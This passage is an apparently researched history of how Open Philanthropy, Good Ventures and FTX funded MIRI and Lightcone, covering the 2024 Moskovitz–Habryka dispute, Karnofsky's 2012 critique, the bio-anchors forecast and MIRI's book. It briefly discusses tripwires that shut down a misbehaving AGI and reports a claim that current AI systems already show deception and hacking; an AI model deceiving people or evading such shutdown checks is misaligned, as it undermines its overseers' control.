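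Habryka added that "returning" was not quite the right word, because Lightcone had spent the original money on salaries and rent and needed new money to settle the claim. In 2023 he had asked Open Philanthropy for funds to pay back FTX's creditors, but it declined. The grants ended up costing Lightcone and its later supporters about $2.3M and took up most of Habryka's working time for a year.

Effective Ventures US, a charity that housed several EA organisations, agreed to return all of the roughly $22M it had received from FTX in 2022, according to a discussion under Habryka's quick takes on the EA Forum. Lightcone paid back less than half of what it had received, though it had far less money available.

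### Dependence at its peak

MIRI could have managed without Open Philanthropy's first grant. At the time, it had between $2.4M and $2.6M in reserve, more than a year's spending, and expected other donors to give $1.6M to $2M that year. But by 2020, MIRI would have fallen about $365,000 a month short of its planned spending without Open Philanthropy. A full two-year reserve, about $14.6M at the 2020 budget, would have covered that gap for 40 months. After that, MIRI would have had to find another donor of the same size or shrink considerably.

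Part of the remaining 40% was also tied to EA. MIRI's 2020 announcement lists $100,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund, which the Centre for Effective Altruism managed. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative gave $300,000, half of what MIRI had expected.

A large funder can also discourage smaller ones. In 2016 MIRI's income from other donors fell well behind its forecast. MIRI had received only about $1.02M from them when one of its staff reviewed the figures. He worried that donors might be relying on Open Philanthropy to fund MIRI, or might have taken its grant as a sign that they should give less. Nobody showed that this was the cause. But if a grant drives away other donors, the charity depends on the funder more than the size of the grant suggests.

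Lightcone was at its largest in 2022, when its three main funders were the FTX Future Fund, Open Philanthropy and SFF. By Habryka's rough accounting, the first two provided about two-thirds of the money. FTX's collapse eliminated the Future Fund within days, and Lightcone's annual spending later fell from about $8M to about $3M. Lightcone survived, so its dependence wasn't total, but it could not have stayed at its 2022 size on the money that remained.

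### How much say the funders gained

None of these grant announcements mentions a board seat or a veto over projects. Open Philanthropy had its clearest influence over CFAR. Before deciding whether to renew the $1,035,000 grant, it planned to check whether CFAR had reached milestones that CFAR itself had proposed. These included:

- publishing data on how many alumni had changed their career plans
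- producing better accounts, with quarterly financial reports to its board
- improving its donor database and its relations with large donors.

Although CFAR had helped write the list of milestones, it was short of money and would have found them hard to ignore. Most of the milestones concerned management, but the first encouraged CFAR to judge its workshops by how many people went on to work on causes that EA funders valued.

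The pressure on MIRI was weaker. Open Philanthropy warned in 2016 that it was unlikely to keep renewing its support for more than two or three years without a stronger case for the research, and suggested that good results from a newer machine learning programme might help. MIRI had announced that programme in May, before the grant, so the grant cannot have prompted it, though years of conversation with the funder might have played a part. MIRI eventually won the larger grant for logical induction, which came from the theoretical agenda that Open Philanthropy had doubted. MIRI had kept to its own research, and Open Philanthropy had moved closer to MIRI's view of it.

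MIRI also influenced Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that its early conversations with MIRI had contributed to its decision to make AI risk one of its main causes, and it expected to ask MIRI's staff for more advice as its spending on AI grew. It doesn't seem to have tried to dictate MIRI's research, and it was not well placed to do so, since it had learned about the subject partly from MIRI.

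FTX influenced Lightcone mainly by making money seem plentiful. Habryka recalls that this encouraged him to expand aggressively, and that he therefore never planned for Lighthaven to cover its own costs. Lightcone bought the hotel that became Lighthaven for $16.5M and spent about $6M renovating it. When FTX failed, Lightcone still owed about $1M a year in interest on the property.

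## How Good Ventures stopped funding rationalist community work

Open Philanthropy was one of Lightcone's main funders in 2022, but by the end of 2024 it could no longer use Good Ventures' money to support Lightcone at all. It had reduced its support in 2023, and in June 2024 Good Ventures decided to leave several areas, which turned out to include rationalist community building. Dustin Moskovitz and Oliver Habryka argued about the decision at length on the EA Forum, and their exchange is the fullest public account of why the funding stopped.

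### The exit grant of 2023

Open Philanthropy recommended $2.96M over two years for Lightcone in 2023. This included a $370,000 exit grant, a final payment that gives a grantee time to find other funders or wind the work down. The rest was for LessWrong and exploratory new projects. Habryka later wrote that losing support for everything outside LessWrong was a large part of why he stopped working on Lightspeed Grants, a programme he had hoped would bring new donors into the field.

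The grants totaled $1.48M a year, about a third less than the $2.25M a year implied by the September 2022 support that Longterm Wiki records. The two funding periods may have overlapped, in which case income fell later than the award dates suggest.

Open Philanthropy gave no reason for the exit when it announced the grants. Its staff may have thought that LessWrong was the best part of Lightcone, which would fit their survey results. The exit may also have been an early sign of Moskovitz's discomfort. He later said that he had tried to "take a scalpel to the problem" before making broader cuts. In *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* (2025), a podcast interview, Habryka dates the change in Moskovitz's attitude to between mid-2023 and early 2024. That timing suggests a connection, but neither man's remark is specifically about the exit grant.

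### The announcement of June 2024

On 14 June 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding "a handful of sub-causes" within its larger programmes. They made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking and less than 10% of any one focus area. It planned to keep increasing its giving in the remaining areas, but by default would not take on new causes in the near term.

Good Ventures said it had expanded quickly over the previous couple of years and that each new cause had taken more of its leaders' time and energy than planned. It now wanted to focus on fewer strategies, to which its leaders felt more committed. It took responsibility for the decision, saying that Open Philanthropy's staff had not made it, and told the affected grantees that the decision did not reflect the value of their work. It accepted that it was very likely giving up significant opportunities to do good.

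The change was small for Good Ventures. Moskovitz and Tuna gave roughly $600M in 2025, and at that rate 5% would be about $30M a year. The grants Lightcone received in 2023 were about a twentieth of that $30M, but they were a large part of its income.

Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, shared the news on the EA Forum and apologised to the grantees for the surprise. He called the field's reliance on a single funder a structural risk and invited other donors to get in touch. He also warned that Open Philanthropy would set a higher bar for any grant that might take up much of Good Ventures' limited attention. Grantees outside the abandoned areas could therefore lose funding too if their work looked likely to need explaining.

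Neither organisation published a list of the areas. Berger named only one, research into whether digital minds could deserve moral consideration, which he described as a possible new area that Good Ventures did not plan to fund. The cuts were not aimed only at rationalists. Forum readers inferred that the other areas included the welfare of wild animals and of invertebrates such as farmed shrimp. Rethink Priorities, a research group, lost support for its work on both, although another foundation agreed to fund its insect work through 2026.

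The rule for rationalist work became public mainly through Habryka, who reported in *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people* that Good Ventures would not accept any future recommendation to fund Lightcone. As he understood it, Open Philanthropy could not use Good Ventures' money for a project that did almost any "rationality community building", even if this was a small part of the project, and even if there was a strong case for funding the project on other grounds. Habryka found the exact boundaries unclear, but thought Lightcone was "solidly out".

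### Moskovitz's reasons

Moskovitz answered critics in the comments under Berger's post. He has since deleted his account, so the Forum now shows his comments as anonymous, and *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* warns that some of the other anonymous comments are not his. Two copies of his user page, saved before the deletion, list many of the comments under his name. Another participant quoted several more as his during the discussion, and Habryka replied to a few in terms that fit only him. Together, this evidence identifies Moskovitz as the writer of the main arguments on Good Ventures' side.

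One of Moskovitz's arguments was that he spent some energy on nearly every cause he funded, and that causes he doubted were harder to keep up. He gave the example of insect welfare, where the grants were small, but after thinking about the subject for a long time he was still not convinced that the money wouldn't do more for chickens, cows or pigs. He wanted someone who felt strongly about insects to take over. His political giving was also stressful because he worried about retribution, but he had the conviction to continue it.

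Moskovitz chose to cut work that he had low conviction in and that had the "highest pain potential". Rationalist community work qualified partly because of the community's norms. Rationalists value "decoupling", which means judging a claim separately from its associations and its author's other beliefs. Moskovitz thought this had turned into "a kind of purity test", in which the community welcomed people with the most fringe opinions so long as they held at least one view that was both contrarian and true. He did not want to keep finding that he had paid for a platform for someone he loathed.

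Nathan Young, another commenter, disputed that rationalists were the problem. He thought LessWrong was about as provocative as the EA Forum. He guessed that Moskovitz was partly thinking of Manifest, a conference on prediction markets, and argued that it was hardly more of a rationalist event than an EA one. He also believed that most of Manifest's money had come from Open Philanthropy. Moskovitz replied that rationalists were the ones who actively made room for such views, even in other people's spaces. He added that he could not control which norms effective altruists chose, but could decide whether to fund them.

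Habryka also thought the description was wrong. In his view, rationalists are very selective about whom they come to respect, and refusing to dismiss someone on one subject because of their unpopular opinions on another is very different from welcoming everyone with such opinions. The disagreement was hard to settle because both men were relying on their impressions of the same community.

### Whether reputation was the real motive

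Many readers took this to mean that Moskovitz was worried about bad publicity, a reading he had partly encouraged. Habryka had guessed that he and Tuna objected to work that might hurt their public reputation, or that was "weird" in ways that caused them other problems. Moskovitz answered that this was basically right, though he thought such work also harmed the effective altruism "brand". In the same comment he said he generally believed that all the abandoned areas were valuable in expectation.

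He later withdrew his agreement because he felt everyone had misunderstood it. He had meant to endorse the second half of Habryka's guess, about other downsides, and complained that people kept turning everything he said into "PR risk". He argued that attention, stress and political influence were also constraints, and tighter ones than money. Habryka then clarified that he too had meant more than publicity.

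In the 2025 interview, Habryka still focused on reputation. His main claim was that Moskovitz's growing concern about it had restricted what Open Philanthropy could fund. He said a project had to be *obviously* low-risk, because Open Philanthropy's staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. The hosts acknowledged that the interview was one-sided. Open Philanthropy declined to record an episode of its own but sent a written response, which the hosts read out at the end.

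Reputation was clearly part of the decision, since Moskovitz said that he could not separate himself from grantees "reputationally or otherwise". But it doesn't explain the insect example well, because his stated problem there was that he was unconvinced. He also felt responsible for what he paid for, and might have felt that way even if nobody else found out.

Habryka thought he could avoid much of this burden by not defending every grant. He argued that the public tolerates billionaires spending fortunes on yachts, so it would presumably tolerate some unexplained donations. Another commenter suggested giving a large endowment to an independent organisation that would choose its own grantees. Moskovitz replied that he had once proposed this himself, but his team had convinced him it was naive. He said many people in San Francisco blamed him for supporting a controversial district attorney,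 when he had only funded a group's unrelated work years before it backed the man. If his account is right, critics will hold a donor responsible for something two steps away from the original grant. Buying a yacht doesn't carry this risk, because people don't take it as an endorsement of someone's opinions.

### Whether it was a blacklist

Habryka objected mainly that Good Ventures had described the decision misleadingly. It had said it was concentrating on fewer areas, but AI safety was still a priority and Lightcone worked on AI safety. He therefore thought Good Ventures was "blacklisting" particular methods, associations and conclusions among people who shared its aims.

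He gave work on digital minds as an example of why this was harmful. The people he knew in that field had taken it up because of how they thought AI would develop, and he expected their findings to bear on technical decisions about AI. A funder that ruled out the subject in advance would be deciding which conclusions researchers could reach. He wanted funders to judge people by their consistency and the accuracy of their predictions.

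He asked Moskovitz to let Open Philanthropy decide whether Lightcone's work reduced AI risk, or to assess it himself if Moskovitz had time, but not to approve of everything Lightcone did. Moskovitz replied that time was the problem. He could not know everyone in the community, and he had disagreed with the results of past grants too often to trust the community by default. He also did not trust Open Philanthropy's judgement enough to defer to it.

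This reply is more damaging to the arrangement between the two organisations than anything about rationalist norms. If Moskovitz no longer trusted Open Philanthropy's investigations in some area, a favourable investigation could not help a grantee there, and he could only check each grant himself or stop funding the area.

He chose to stop funding the community, writing that "broad strokes" had been necessary to get rid of enough of the work that was causing trouble. He would rather lose some potential value than remain responsible for the community, even if funding it seemed to do good on balance. Habryka thanked him for being clear and called the summary reasonable, though he still thought the original announcement should have been more open about it. By then they roughly agreed about what Good Ventures had done but still disagreed about whether it was wise.

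### Who would stay away

Habryka also predicted that the cuts would drive serious people away. He argued that work on strange and neglected questions had done much to attract donors such as Jaan Tallinn, Jed McCaleb and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. His examples included MIRI, LessWrong, and research on decision theory and wild animal suffering. He expected the world's "most ethical and smartest people" to lose interest without such work. He thought a funder who gave in to reputational threats would make it harder for researchers to follow arguments to unpopular conclusions.

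Moskovitz doubted that these three donors would have stayed away if Open Philanthropy had not funded the work. He suspected that a different approach could have built a much larger coalition. He had seen the movement become less and less appealing to other funders, and he linked this to the projects he was now ceasing to fund.

Open Philanthropy's money can't have first drawn Tallinn and McCaleb to MIRI, which supports his narrower point. Tallinn was already a donor by 2011 and McCaleb gave in 2013, whereas Open Philanthropy made its first grant to MIRI in 2016. The dates are also compatible with Habryka's broader claim that unusual research attracts unusual donors, since MIRI was doing that kind of research before then. It is harder to test whether ending the grants would put off future donors, and each man thought the other's approach was scaring people away.

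Moskovitz also suggested that Habryka treat the episode as evidence of how his ideas came across to people he might want to win over. Habryka agreed that he should, to some extent.

### What Open Philanthropy's staff thought

Moskovitz stressed that many of Open Philanthropy's employees agreed with Habryka rather than with him, and wanted to keep working with Habryka. He acknowledged that his decision had a chilling effect on them and said he would try to reduce it.

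Eli Rose, one of those employees, worked on the Open Philanthropy team that tries to bring more people into fields such as AI safety, and had handled several of its grants to Lightcone. In a public comment on Habryka's 2024 funding appeal, he said that LessWrong and the Alignment Forum had been "strongly positive" for his team's goals and would probably remain so into the medium term. He thought readers who shared Lightcone's aims could reasonably consider it one of their best donation options.

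Part of Habryka's evidence was Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey, with about 200 respondents, and a second one in 2023, with about 350. In the second survey, respondents picked the influences that had mattered most to them. According to *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, 80,000 Hours came up about 125 times, university groups 90 and the main series of EA conferences 70. LessWrong, excluding Yudkowsky's writing, came up about 40 times, and Lightcone's other work 15. Habryka divided these counts by rough budgets and got 6.8 mentions per million dollars for Lightcone, 6.4 for 80,000 Hours and 3.6 for the conferences. He admitted this was an "abuse of numbers".

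Rose thought the general method was sensible but rough. The surveys were poor at detecting harm, because Open Philanthropy had invited people who were now doing work it liked. He also suspected that extra money for LessWrong would achieve much less than the average indicated, since users write most of its content for free. He guessed, very loosely, that the drop-off was three to ten times steeper than at many other grantees. He had no strong view on Lightcone's other projects. He had never felt much affinity with LessWrong, which makes his praise for it somewhat more persuasive.

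He added that Open Philanthropy had never decided whether to keep funding Lightcone, or how much to give, because Good Ventures left the area first. He wasn't sure what the decision would have been. Good Ventures therefore did not overrule a recommendation to renew the grants, and Lightcone might have received a smaller grant or none at all even without the ban.

### The partial reopening of October 2025

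Good Ventures later reversed some of its exclusions. In October 2025, Berger announced that it was again willing to consider recommendations on digital minds, a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work, and a few smaller areas such as "macrostrategy", the study of what matters most for humanity's long-term future. For now, it would assess all of these except digital minds case by case. He did not think the change was very large in practice, because by then Open Philanthropy had more money from other donors.

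His announcement did not include rationalist community building. At the end of 2025, Habryka complained that Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) still seemed to have some kind of blacklist against Lightcone. He expected to depend mainly on individual donors through at least 2026. Coefficient Giving has given no public sign of changing its position since. Moskovitz gave $10M directly to MIRI in 2026, but MIRI has a different purpose from Lightcone, so the gift doesn't show that Lightcone has become eligible again.

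### A separation imposed on Lightcone

Moskovitz ended the funding, although Lightcone wanted it and Habryka argued for a chance to earn it. Open Philanthropy's staff, rather than Moskovitz, may have decided on the 2023 cut, which came with an exit grant, but Lightcone did not choose to leave then either.

Moskovitz believed the break could be good for both sides. He told Habryka that rationalists should find funders who sincerely shared their approach, and that this would create a "more coherent and robust" community that did not need to be tied to everything else effective altruists did. Habryka had wanted other funders for years and had worked on grantmaking tools to attract them. He had come to believe that the combined grants of Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy were "quite bad for the world". He recommended that a large new donor hire staff away from Open Philanthropy and set up a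 separate organisation, because he did not think Open Philanthropy could ignore Moskovitz's wishes.

Both men therefore had reasons to want more distance from each other, and Habryka was not willing to give up the norms that Moskovitz disliked to bring them closer. But Habryka wanted to add other funders before losing Good Ventures. Lightcone ended up freer of Good Ventures' influence than he had planned, and its budget became much harder to fund.

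The end of Good Ventures' funding was also not a complete break with effective altruism. In mid-2025 Lightcone received money from the EA Infrastructure Fund, which supports projects that build the movement. Under Good Ventures' rule, Open Philanthropy's staff could still read LessWrong, recommend it to others or, as Rose did, encourage people to donate.

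## Public disputes over research, strategy and conduct

The 2024 argument between Moskovitz and Habryka was about whether one side should fund the other. By then, leaders of MIRI and Lightcone had publicly disagreed with people from GiveWell, Open Philanthropy and the wider EA movement for more than a decade. They argued over the quality of MIRI's work, when powerful AI would arrive and the conduct of a community that both sides had helped to build. Since 2025 they have also argued over MIRI's case for halting AI development. These disputes could mean that rationalists and effective altruists are separate groups, or that each cares a great deal about convincing the other.

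### Karnofsky's essay on the Singularity Institute

GiveWell's readers had repeatedly asked it to evaluate the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) explained why GiveWell still would not recommend the institute. He published the essay on LessWrong on 11 May, rather than on GiveWell's blog, because he thought everyone interested would see it there.

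The institute wanted to make sure that the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), a computer far more intelligent than people in every relevant way, would be "Friendly", meaning that its goals would be reasonably compatible with what humans want. Karnofsky thought this work would most likely have no effect. If it did have one, he expected it to increase the risk of human extinction.

His reason was that a Friendly AGI would be extremely dangerous even if its builders did their best. Even if the institute had a formal argument that its design was safe, and 100 very intelligent people with relevant experience had checked it, he put the chance of disaster above 90%, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way.

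Karnofsky also thought the institute had overlooked a safer kind of system, which he called a "tool". Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. An "agent" does the same calculation but carries out the best action itself. If programmers can separate the calculation from the action, they can leave the action out. A tool AGI might then help people solve the safety problem, which would make the institute's earlier theories unnecessary.

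Karnofsky had already discussed this idea with Jaan Tallinn in a published exchange (Tallinn and Karnofsky 2011). Tallinn said he wanted to see research on "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut down an AGI if it behaved abnormally. Karnofsky doubted that anyone could do useful work so far in advance. He compared some of the institute's research to designing Facebook before the internet was in use. In 2012 he estimated a chance of over 90% that the institute's distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would turn out to be meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant.

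The rest of the essay criticised the organisation. Karnofsky saw few impressive endorsements or achievements. He thought the staff believed themselves unusually rational without good evidence, and spent most of their time on things other than AI research. He took the 2009 theft as a sign of a major failure in hiring or financial controls. He advised donors who cared about extinction risks to put their money in a donor-advised fund, an account that holds charitable money until the donor recommends a recipient. He thought withholding money from the institute would do more for its mission than giving it.

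Muehlhauser read a draft of Karnofsky's essay and told him that its complaints were generally either correct or ones the institute had not answered clearly. In his *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute* (2012), Muehlhauser accepted many of the criticisms of the institute's management and said he had started to fix the problems before the essay appeared. The institute had won judgments against the two former employees who stole the money, and had recovered several thousand dollars. He defended the years of movement-building by arguing that a serious research team would need at least a few million dollars a year and a pool of talented people who cared about the problem. He also thought reforming the institute would be easier than replacing it, since it already had donors, staff and experience.

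In response to the argument about tools, Yudkowsky argued that a tool that gave advice on hard problems would have to predict the world, search for plans and work out what its user wanted, so its designers would need much the same expertise as the designers of an agent. Its advice could also be impossible to check, and people might have to take it on faith that a DNA sequence it recommended would cure cancer. He also objected to the suggestion that the institute had been negligent, arguing that many well-known AI researchers had proposed solutions to the safety problem and none of them had treated tools as the obvious one.

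Muehlhauser added that people would have strong incentives to build agents. Even if six careful teams built only tools, a seventh could still build an agent. He was right about the incentives, since AI companies now sell systems that act for their users as well as ones that answer questions. But that doesn't settle whether tools would have been safer.

The replies did not change Karnofsky's mind. He thought a broader mission required a more impressive team. He also rejected Muehlhauser's premise that reducing the risk of extinction should outweigh almost every other way of helping humanity. Karnofsky (2016) recalled that most of the MIRI supporters he met had relied mainly on the claim that even an infinitesimal chance of success would make it the best charity. For some time he thought this was the main disagreement. Yet he had noted in 2012 that the institute's leading figures, including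 Yudkowsky, rejected that argument too.

The institute had its own donors and did not need GiveWell's approval to continue. Over the next year or so it sold the Singularity Summit, left rationality training to CFAR and concentrated on technical research. These changes partly addressed Karnofsky's complaint about how the staff spent their time, but Muehlhauser's reforms were already under way, so it is unclear how much the essay contributed. Karnofsky's influence grew later, when he led the organisation that became MIRI's largest funder.

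### The "biological anchors" forecast

In 2020 Open Philanthropy asked Ajeya Cotra, one of its senior researchers, to estimate when AI would be powerful enough to transform the world. Her 169-page report gave a 10% chance of such AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to *Biological Anchors* (2022) by Scott Alexander, a blogger popular with both rationalists and effective altruists. Alexander thought the report was likely to affect millions of dollars in grants.

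Cotra's method had four steps:

1. Estimate how much computation it would take to train such an AI. Cotra based her guesses on biology, which is where the name "anchors" comes from. Some started from the computing power of a human brain. One started from all the computation in the brains of every animal in evolutionary history.
2. Combine the guesses into a weighted average, giving more weight to the plausible ones.
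3. Project how much computation developers would be able to use each year. This depends on how much they spend, how fast computing gets cheaper and how fast better algorithms reduce the amount needed.
4. Find the year in which the available computation reaches the required amount.

Yudkowsky attacked the forecast in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), an essay written as a dialogue. It opens in 1988, when the roboticist Hans Moravec projected that strong AI would arrive in about 2010, and a later character is called "OpenPhil". Yudkowsky argued that comparisons with biology are of very little use for predicting when AGI will arrive, because researchers may discover methods that use computation quite differently. For other reasons, he also thought Open Philanthropy's dates were too late.

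Karnofsky replied that Yudkowsky had mischaracterised the report by giving the impression that Cotra had assumed transformative AI would come from current machine learning methods. He distinguished between putting a bound on the date and pinpointing it. If current methods could produce such AI by a certain year, a better method could only bring the date forward. This is a fair defence of a modest reading of the report, but it makes the 50% date less useful to a funder, who needs to know how much earlier AI might come. Karnofsky also said he was not addressing the more general objection to this way of forecasting.

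The forecast now looks about 20 years too late. Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) puts most current estimates for AGI between the late 2020s and the 2040s. By 2022, Cotra had already moved her own estimate to 2040. Alexander attributes most of the error to her estimate of algorithmic progress. She had expected better algorithms to make training about 30% more efficient each year, but later data put the gain at about 200%. She had relied mainly on a study of an easy image-recognition task, where researchers had already found most of the improvements. She had also warned that she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

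The effect was large because the gains compound. Alexander reports that Cotra's model and a later update by Tom Davidson implied that effective computation would grow by a factor of about 3.6 a year, when the actual factor was 10.7. Closing a gap of twelve orders of magnitude (a factor of a trillion) would take about 22 years at the slower rate and about 12 at the faster one. When John Crox put the newer figures into Davidson's version in 2025, its estimate moved from 2043 to 2030.

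Alexander thought that Yudkowsky had been right about the date but mostly wrong about the reason. Current methods have kept improving fairly predictably, and the new paradigm that Yudkowsky thought might overturn the calculation has not appeared. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026), a LessWrong post, disputes Alexander's assessment, arguing that developers got much of the recent progress by letting models compute for longer when they answer, which Cotra had not modelled. It also treats Cotra's report as typical of an EA habit of writing long, careful documents about questions that nobody understands well enough to quantify. It says the report "probably made the EAs' policies worse", but names no policy that the report changed.

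Yudkowsky's forecast date was better than Cotra's, but that is weak evidence for his method. One correct forecast could be luck, and Cotra's model would have come close if she had corrected one input. The best argument for his side is that a reader in 2020 could not have known which input to correct.

The dispute also doesn't divide neatly between the two communities. Alexander, who defended much of Cotra's work, is a prominent rationalist. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* acknowledges that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the people behind *AI 2027*, has praised Cotra's model and replaced her biological guesses with his own.

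Yudkowsky published his essay ridiculing Open Philanthropy's main forecast while Open Philanthropy's two-year, $7.7M grant to MIRI was still running. MIRI's dependence on that money did not stop its best-known researcher from publicly attacking the funder's judgement.

### The closing of the Lightcone offices

Lightcone opened a shared office in Berkeley in August 2021 for people working on extinction risk, EA and rationality. Lightcone estimated that 500 to 600 people used the office, including guests. Rent, food and contractors cost about $110,000 a month, and staff time brought the total to roughly $1.4M a year.

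In January 2023 Lightcone told the members that it would close the office on 24 March. Habryka and his colleague Ben Pace had first planned to move it to the hotel that became Lighthaven. They decided instead to make a clean break so that they could "renegotiate our relationship to the entire EA/longtermist ecosystem". (Longtermists give priority to humanity's distant future.)

Habryka explained that he had built the office on the assumption that EA, AI safety and the rationalist community were together roughly on track to solve the world's most important problems. If so, helping them all to grow was a good use of Lightcone's time. He no longer believed this. He thought FTX was an extreme case of something common in the community, which he described as a somewhat deceptive relationship to the world and a willingness to pursue aggressive plans on simplistic moral reasoning. A list of his doubts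 from October 2022 shows that many of them were older than FTX's collapse. He worried that:

- talking about the dangers of AGI had made more people want to build it
- much supposed safety research was hard to distinguish from research that made AI more powerful
- aggressive EA recruitment was displacing the rationalist community in the Bay Area
- influential people were asking him to remove harmless LessWrong posts, apparently for the sake of reputation. One post argued that OpenAI did not take AI safety very seriously.

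Pace also had practical complaints. Running two sites took up too much of the team's attention, and the members had started fewer projects together than he had hoped. He objected as well to where the community's resources were going, and named FTX, OpenAI, Anthropic and the Centre for Effective Altruism as projects that did not seem to follow the principles he cared about. He thought MIRI and CFAR did follow them, but they had closed down or lacked support.

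The people who used the office described it more favourably. Pace interviewed the leaders of the three organisations based there and 13 individual members, for about 45 minutes each. He learned of benefits he had not known about and became more hopeful about building something similar in future, but he and Habryka still closed the office.

Money may have mattered more than their messages suggest. FTX had failed two months earlier, and closing the office ended a large monthly expense. But cost alone would not explain why Habryka blamed his own earlier work, or why he had written down most of the same concerns while FTX still seemed rich.

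Lightcone wanted more distance from effective altruism over a year before Good Ventures cut off its funding, although it still wanted the grants. This complicates the idea that effective altruists pushed Lightcone away. Lightcone was also able to act on that wish. Open Philanthropy's $4.5M of support in September 2022 was partly for the offices, and Lightcone chose to close them about six months later. The closure is good evidence that Lightcone was institutionally independent, but weaker evidence that it belonged to a separate community, because Habryka was criticising something he said he had helped to build.

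### MIRI's book, Anthropic and a halt

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that building superintelligent AI would very probably kill everyone, and MIRI now wants governments to halt its development. In a critical review in *Asterisk Magazine*, Clara Collier found the book more accessible than their earlier work but less coherent, and thought they had failed to update their beliefs. She wrote that in 2008 Yudkowsky had in mind AI that programmers would write by hand, and that for years he doubted neural networks. He has admitted that this was a mistake. Yet he had reached the same conclusions about modern AI, which consists of neural networks trained on enormous amounts of data. Collier suggested that training on human writing might give these systems some human values.

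A user called Yarrow raised the review on the EA Forum, in a discussion of MIRI's fundraising that continued into January 2026. Duncan Sabien, who works for MIRI but was giving his own understanding, answered that Yudkowsky's case had never centered on the type of AI, but on how capable a system was and how precisely people could specify its goals. He thought neural networks made the problem harder, because developers grow them without understanding how they work. He added that the book's supplementary material addressed Collier's point at length, and accused her of getting basic facts about the book wrong.

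Another Forum user thought Sabien was defending the reasonable claim that superintelligent AI would be hard to make safe, while the book made the much stronger claim that it would almost certainly kill everyone. The user said an AI might also make a deal with people, or have no goals of its own, and argued that MIRI's record of predictions was therefore relevant. Sabien saw no conflict between the two claims, and said that current systems were already showing the deception and hacking that MIRI had warned about.

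His two answers don't fit together very well. If the argument hardly depends on how people build AI, then Yudkowsky's mistake about neural networks barely weakens it, but the misbehaviour of today's neural networks can't strengthen it much either. MIRI can reasonably use that misbehaviour as evidence only if it also accepts that good behaviour would count against its view.

The rationalists' quarrel with Anthropic started before the book. Anthropic is an AI company whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, advised Open Philanthropy on its 2016 review of MIRI. In the messages about the office, Habryka summarised Anthropic's plan as doing a lot of work on more powerful AI so that it would have a say when AI became dangerous, and then behaving better than its rivals. He thought this could work only if outsiders could trust the company's leaders, and he could judge their character only slightly better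 than he had been able to judge that of FTX's leaders. Without that trust, he saw Anthropic as another competitor in an arms race.

In 2024, a reader on the EA Forum asked Habryka why he had praised Google DeepMind's safety team and no other company's. He answered that Anthropic and OpenAI seemed committed to safety methods that let a company build larger models as fast as possible, while DeepMind's team did not. He said he had also seen secrecy agreements at Anthropic and OpenAI that worried him more.

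Halting development is incompatible with Anthropic's plan as Karnofsky described it, whereas in 2012 he and the institute had mostly disagreed about how to make AGI safe. But Habryka did not blame only effective altruists. He thought that rationalists, effective altruists and safety researchers had all played a substantial role in the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. In 2022 he had also argued that "the EA and AI Alignment community" should try to delay AI and accept the resulting conflict with the companies. He still hoped that effective altruists would join his side.

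### One community or two

The way the 2012 dispute was conducted suggests that the participants already knew each other. Karnofsky offered to read up to 50,000 words of official replies, and Muehlhauser sent him 13,940. Two years earlier, in the post where he declined to recommend the institute, Karnofsky told GiveWell's readers that he would attend that year's Singularity Summit and encouraged them to consider going too.

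The contact continued after the essay. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Karnofsky asked MIRI's leaders what each member of the team was doing. They also discussed Paul Christiano, who was developing mathematics that had come out of a MIRI workshop. Three years later Christiano advised Open Philanthropy on the quality of MIRI's research. He was not an outsider, though he may well have judged the research fairly. In Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky (2014), *Conversation on existential risk*, Yudkowsky said he knew Karnofsky's views on the subject mostly from the Effective Altruism Summit.

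Habryka continued to respect the people at Open Philanthropy despite his disagreements with the organization. During the 2024 exchange, he listed work for which he was deeply grateful, including nearly all of Karnofsky's writing, although he disagreed with how Karnofsky had led Open Philanthropy.

Public disagreement is therefore weak evidence about whether there are two communities, because people who share a subject, a few websites and many friends have more to argue about than strangers do. It is better evidence about whether EA organisations controlled MIRI and Lightcone. Both criticised organisations that were paying them, and Lightcone closed a project that one of those organisations had supported. An EA organisation that controlled their staff or strategy would probably have prevented at least some of this. But a charity that is free to criticise a funder may still need the funder's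 money to survive.

The two sides have also become less hopeful of persuading each other. In 2012 Karnofsky described what would change his mind about the institute and said that, if persuaded, he would probably try to raise money for it. In the winter of 2025–26, a Forum user asked MIRI for the kind of evidence that other EA charities provide, such as lists of past projects with their costs and results. Sabien called the agent foundations research and the book successes, and described a large research effort in 2020 and 2021 as a reasonable bet that had produced essentially nothing. He said that MIRI wanted to stay free to try unusual things without justifying each one exhaustively, and that donors who preferred a specific, known product should give it less. He said MIRI still posted on the Forum mostly for the few readers who liked its approach anyway, and because the communities shared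 so much history.

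## Cryptocurrency wealth and other large individual donors

MIRI and Lightcone could risk criticising effective altruist funders partly because they had other rich donors. Between 2017 and 2023, people who had made money in cryptocurrency gave MIRI about $22M and Lightcone $2M. One of them, an anonymous investor, has given MIRI more than Open Philanthropy gave it in total.

### The gifts since 2017

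| Date | Donor | Recipient | Asset | Value | Announced conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2017 | Anonymous Ethereum investor | MIRI | Ether (ETH) | $1.01M | None |
| Before May 2021, partly in 2017 | Vitalik Buterin | MIRI | Not stated | Over $1M | None |
| May 2021 | The same anonymous investor | MIRI | 3,001 MKR | $15,592,829 | At most $2.5M a year until 2025 |
| 12 May 2021 | Vitalik Buterin | MIRI | 1,050 ETH | $4,378,159 | None |
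| 2023 | Vitalik Buterin | Lightcone | Not stated | $1M | None |
| 2023 | Jed McCaleb | Lightcone | Not stated | $1M | None |

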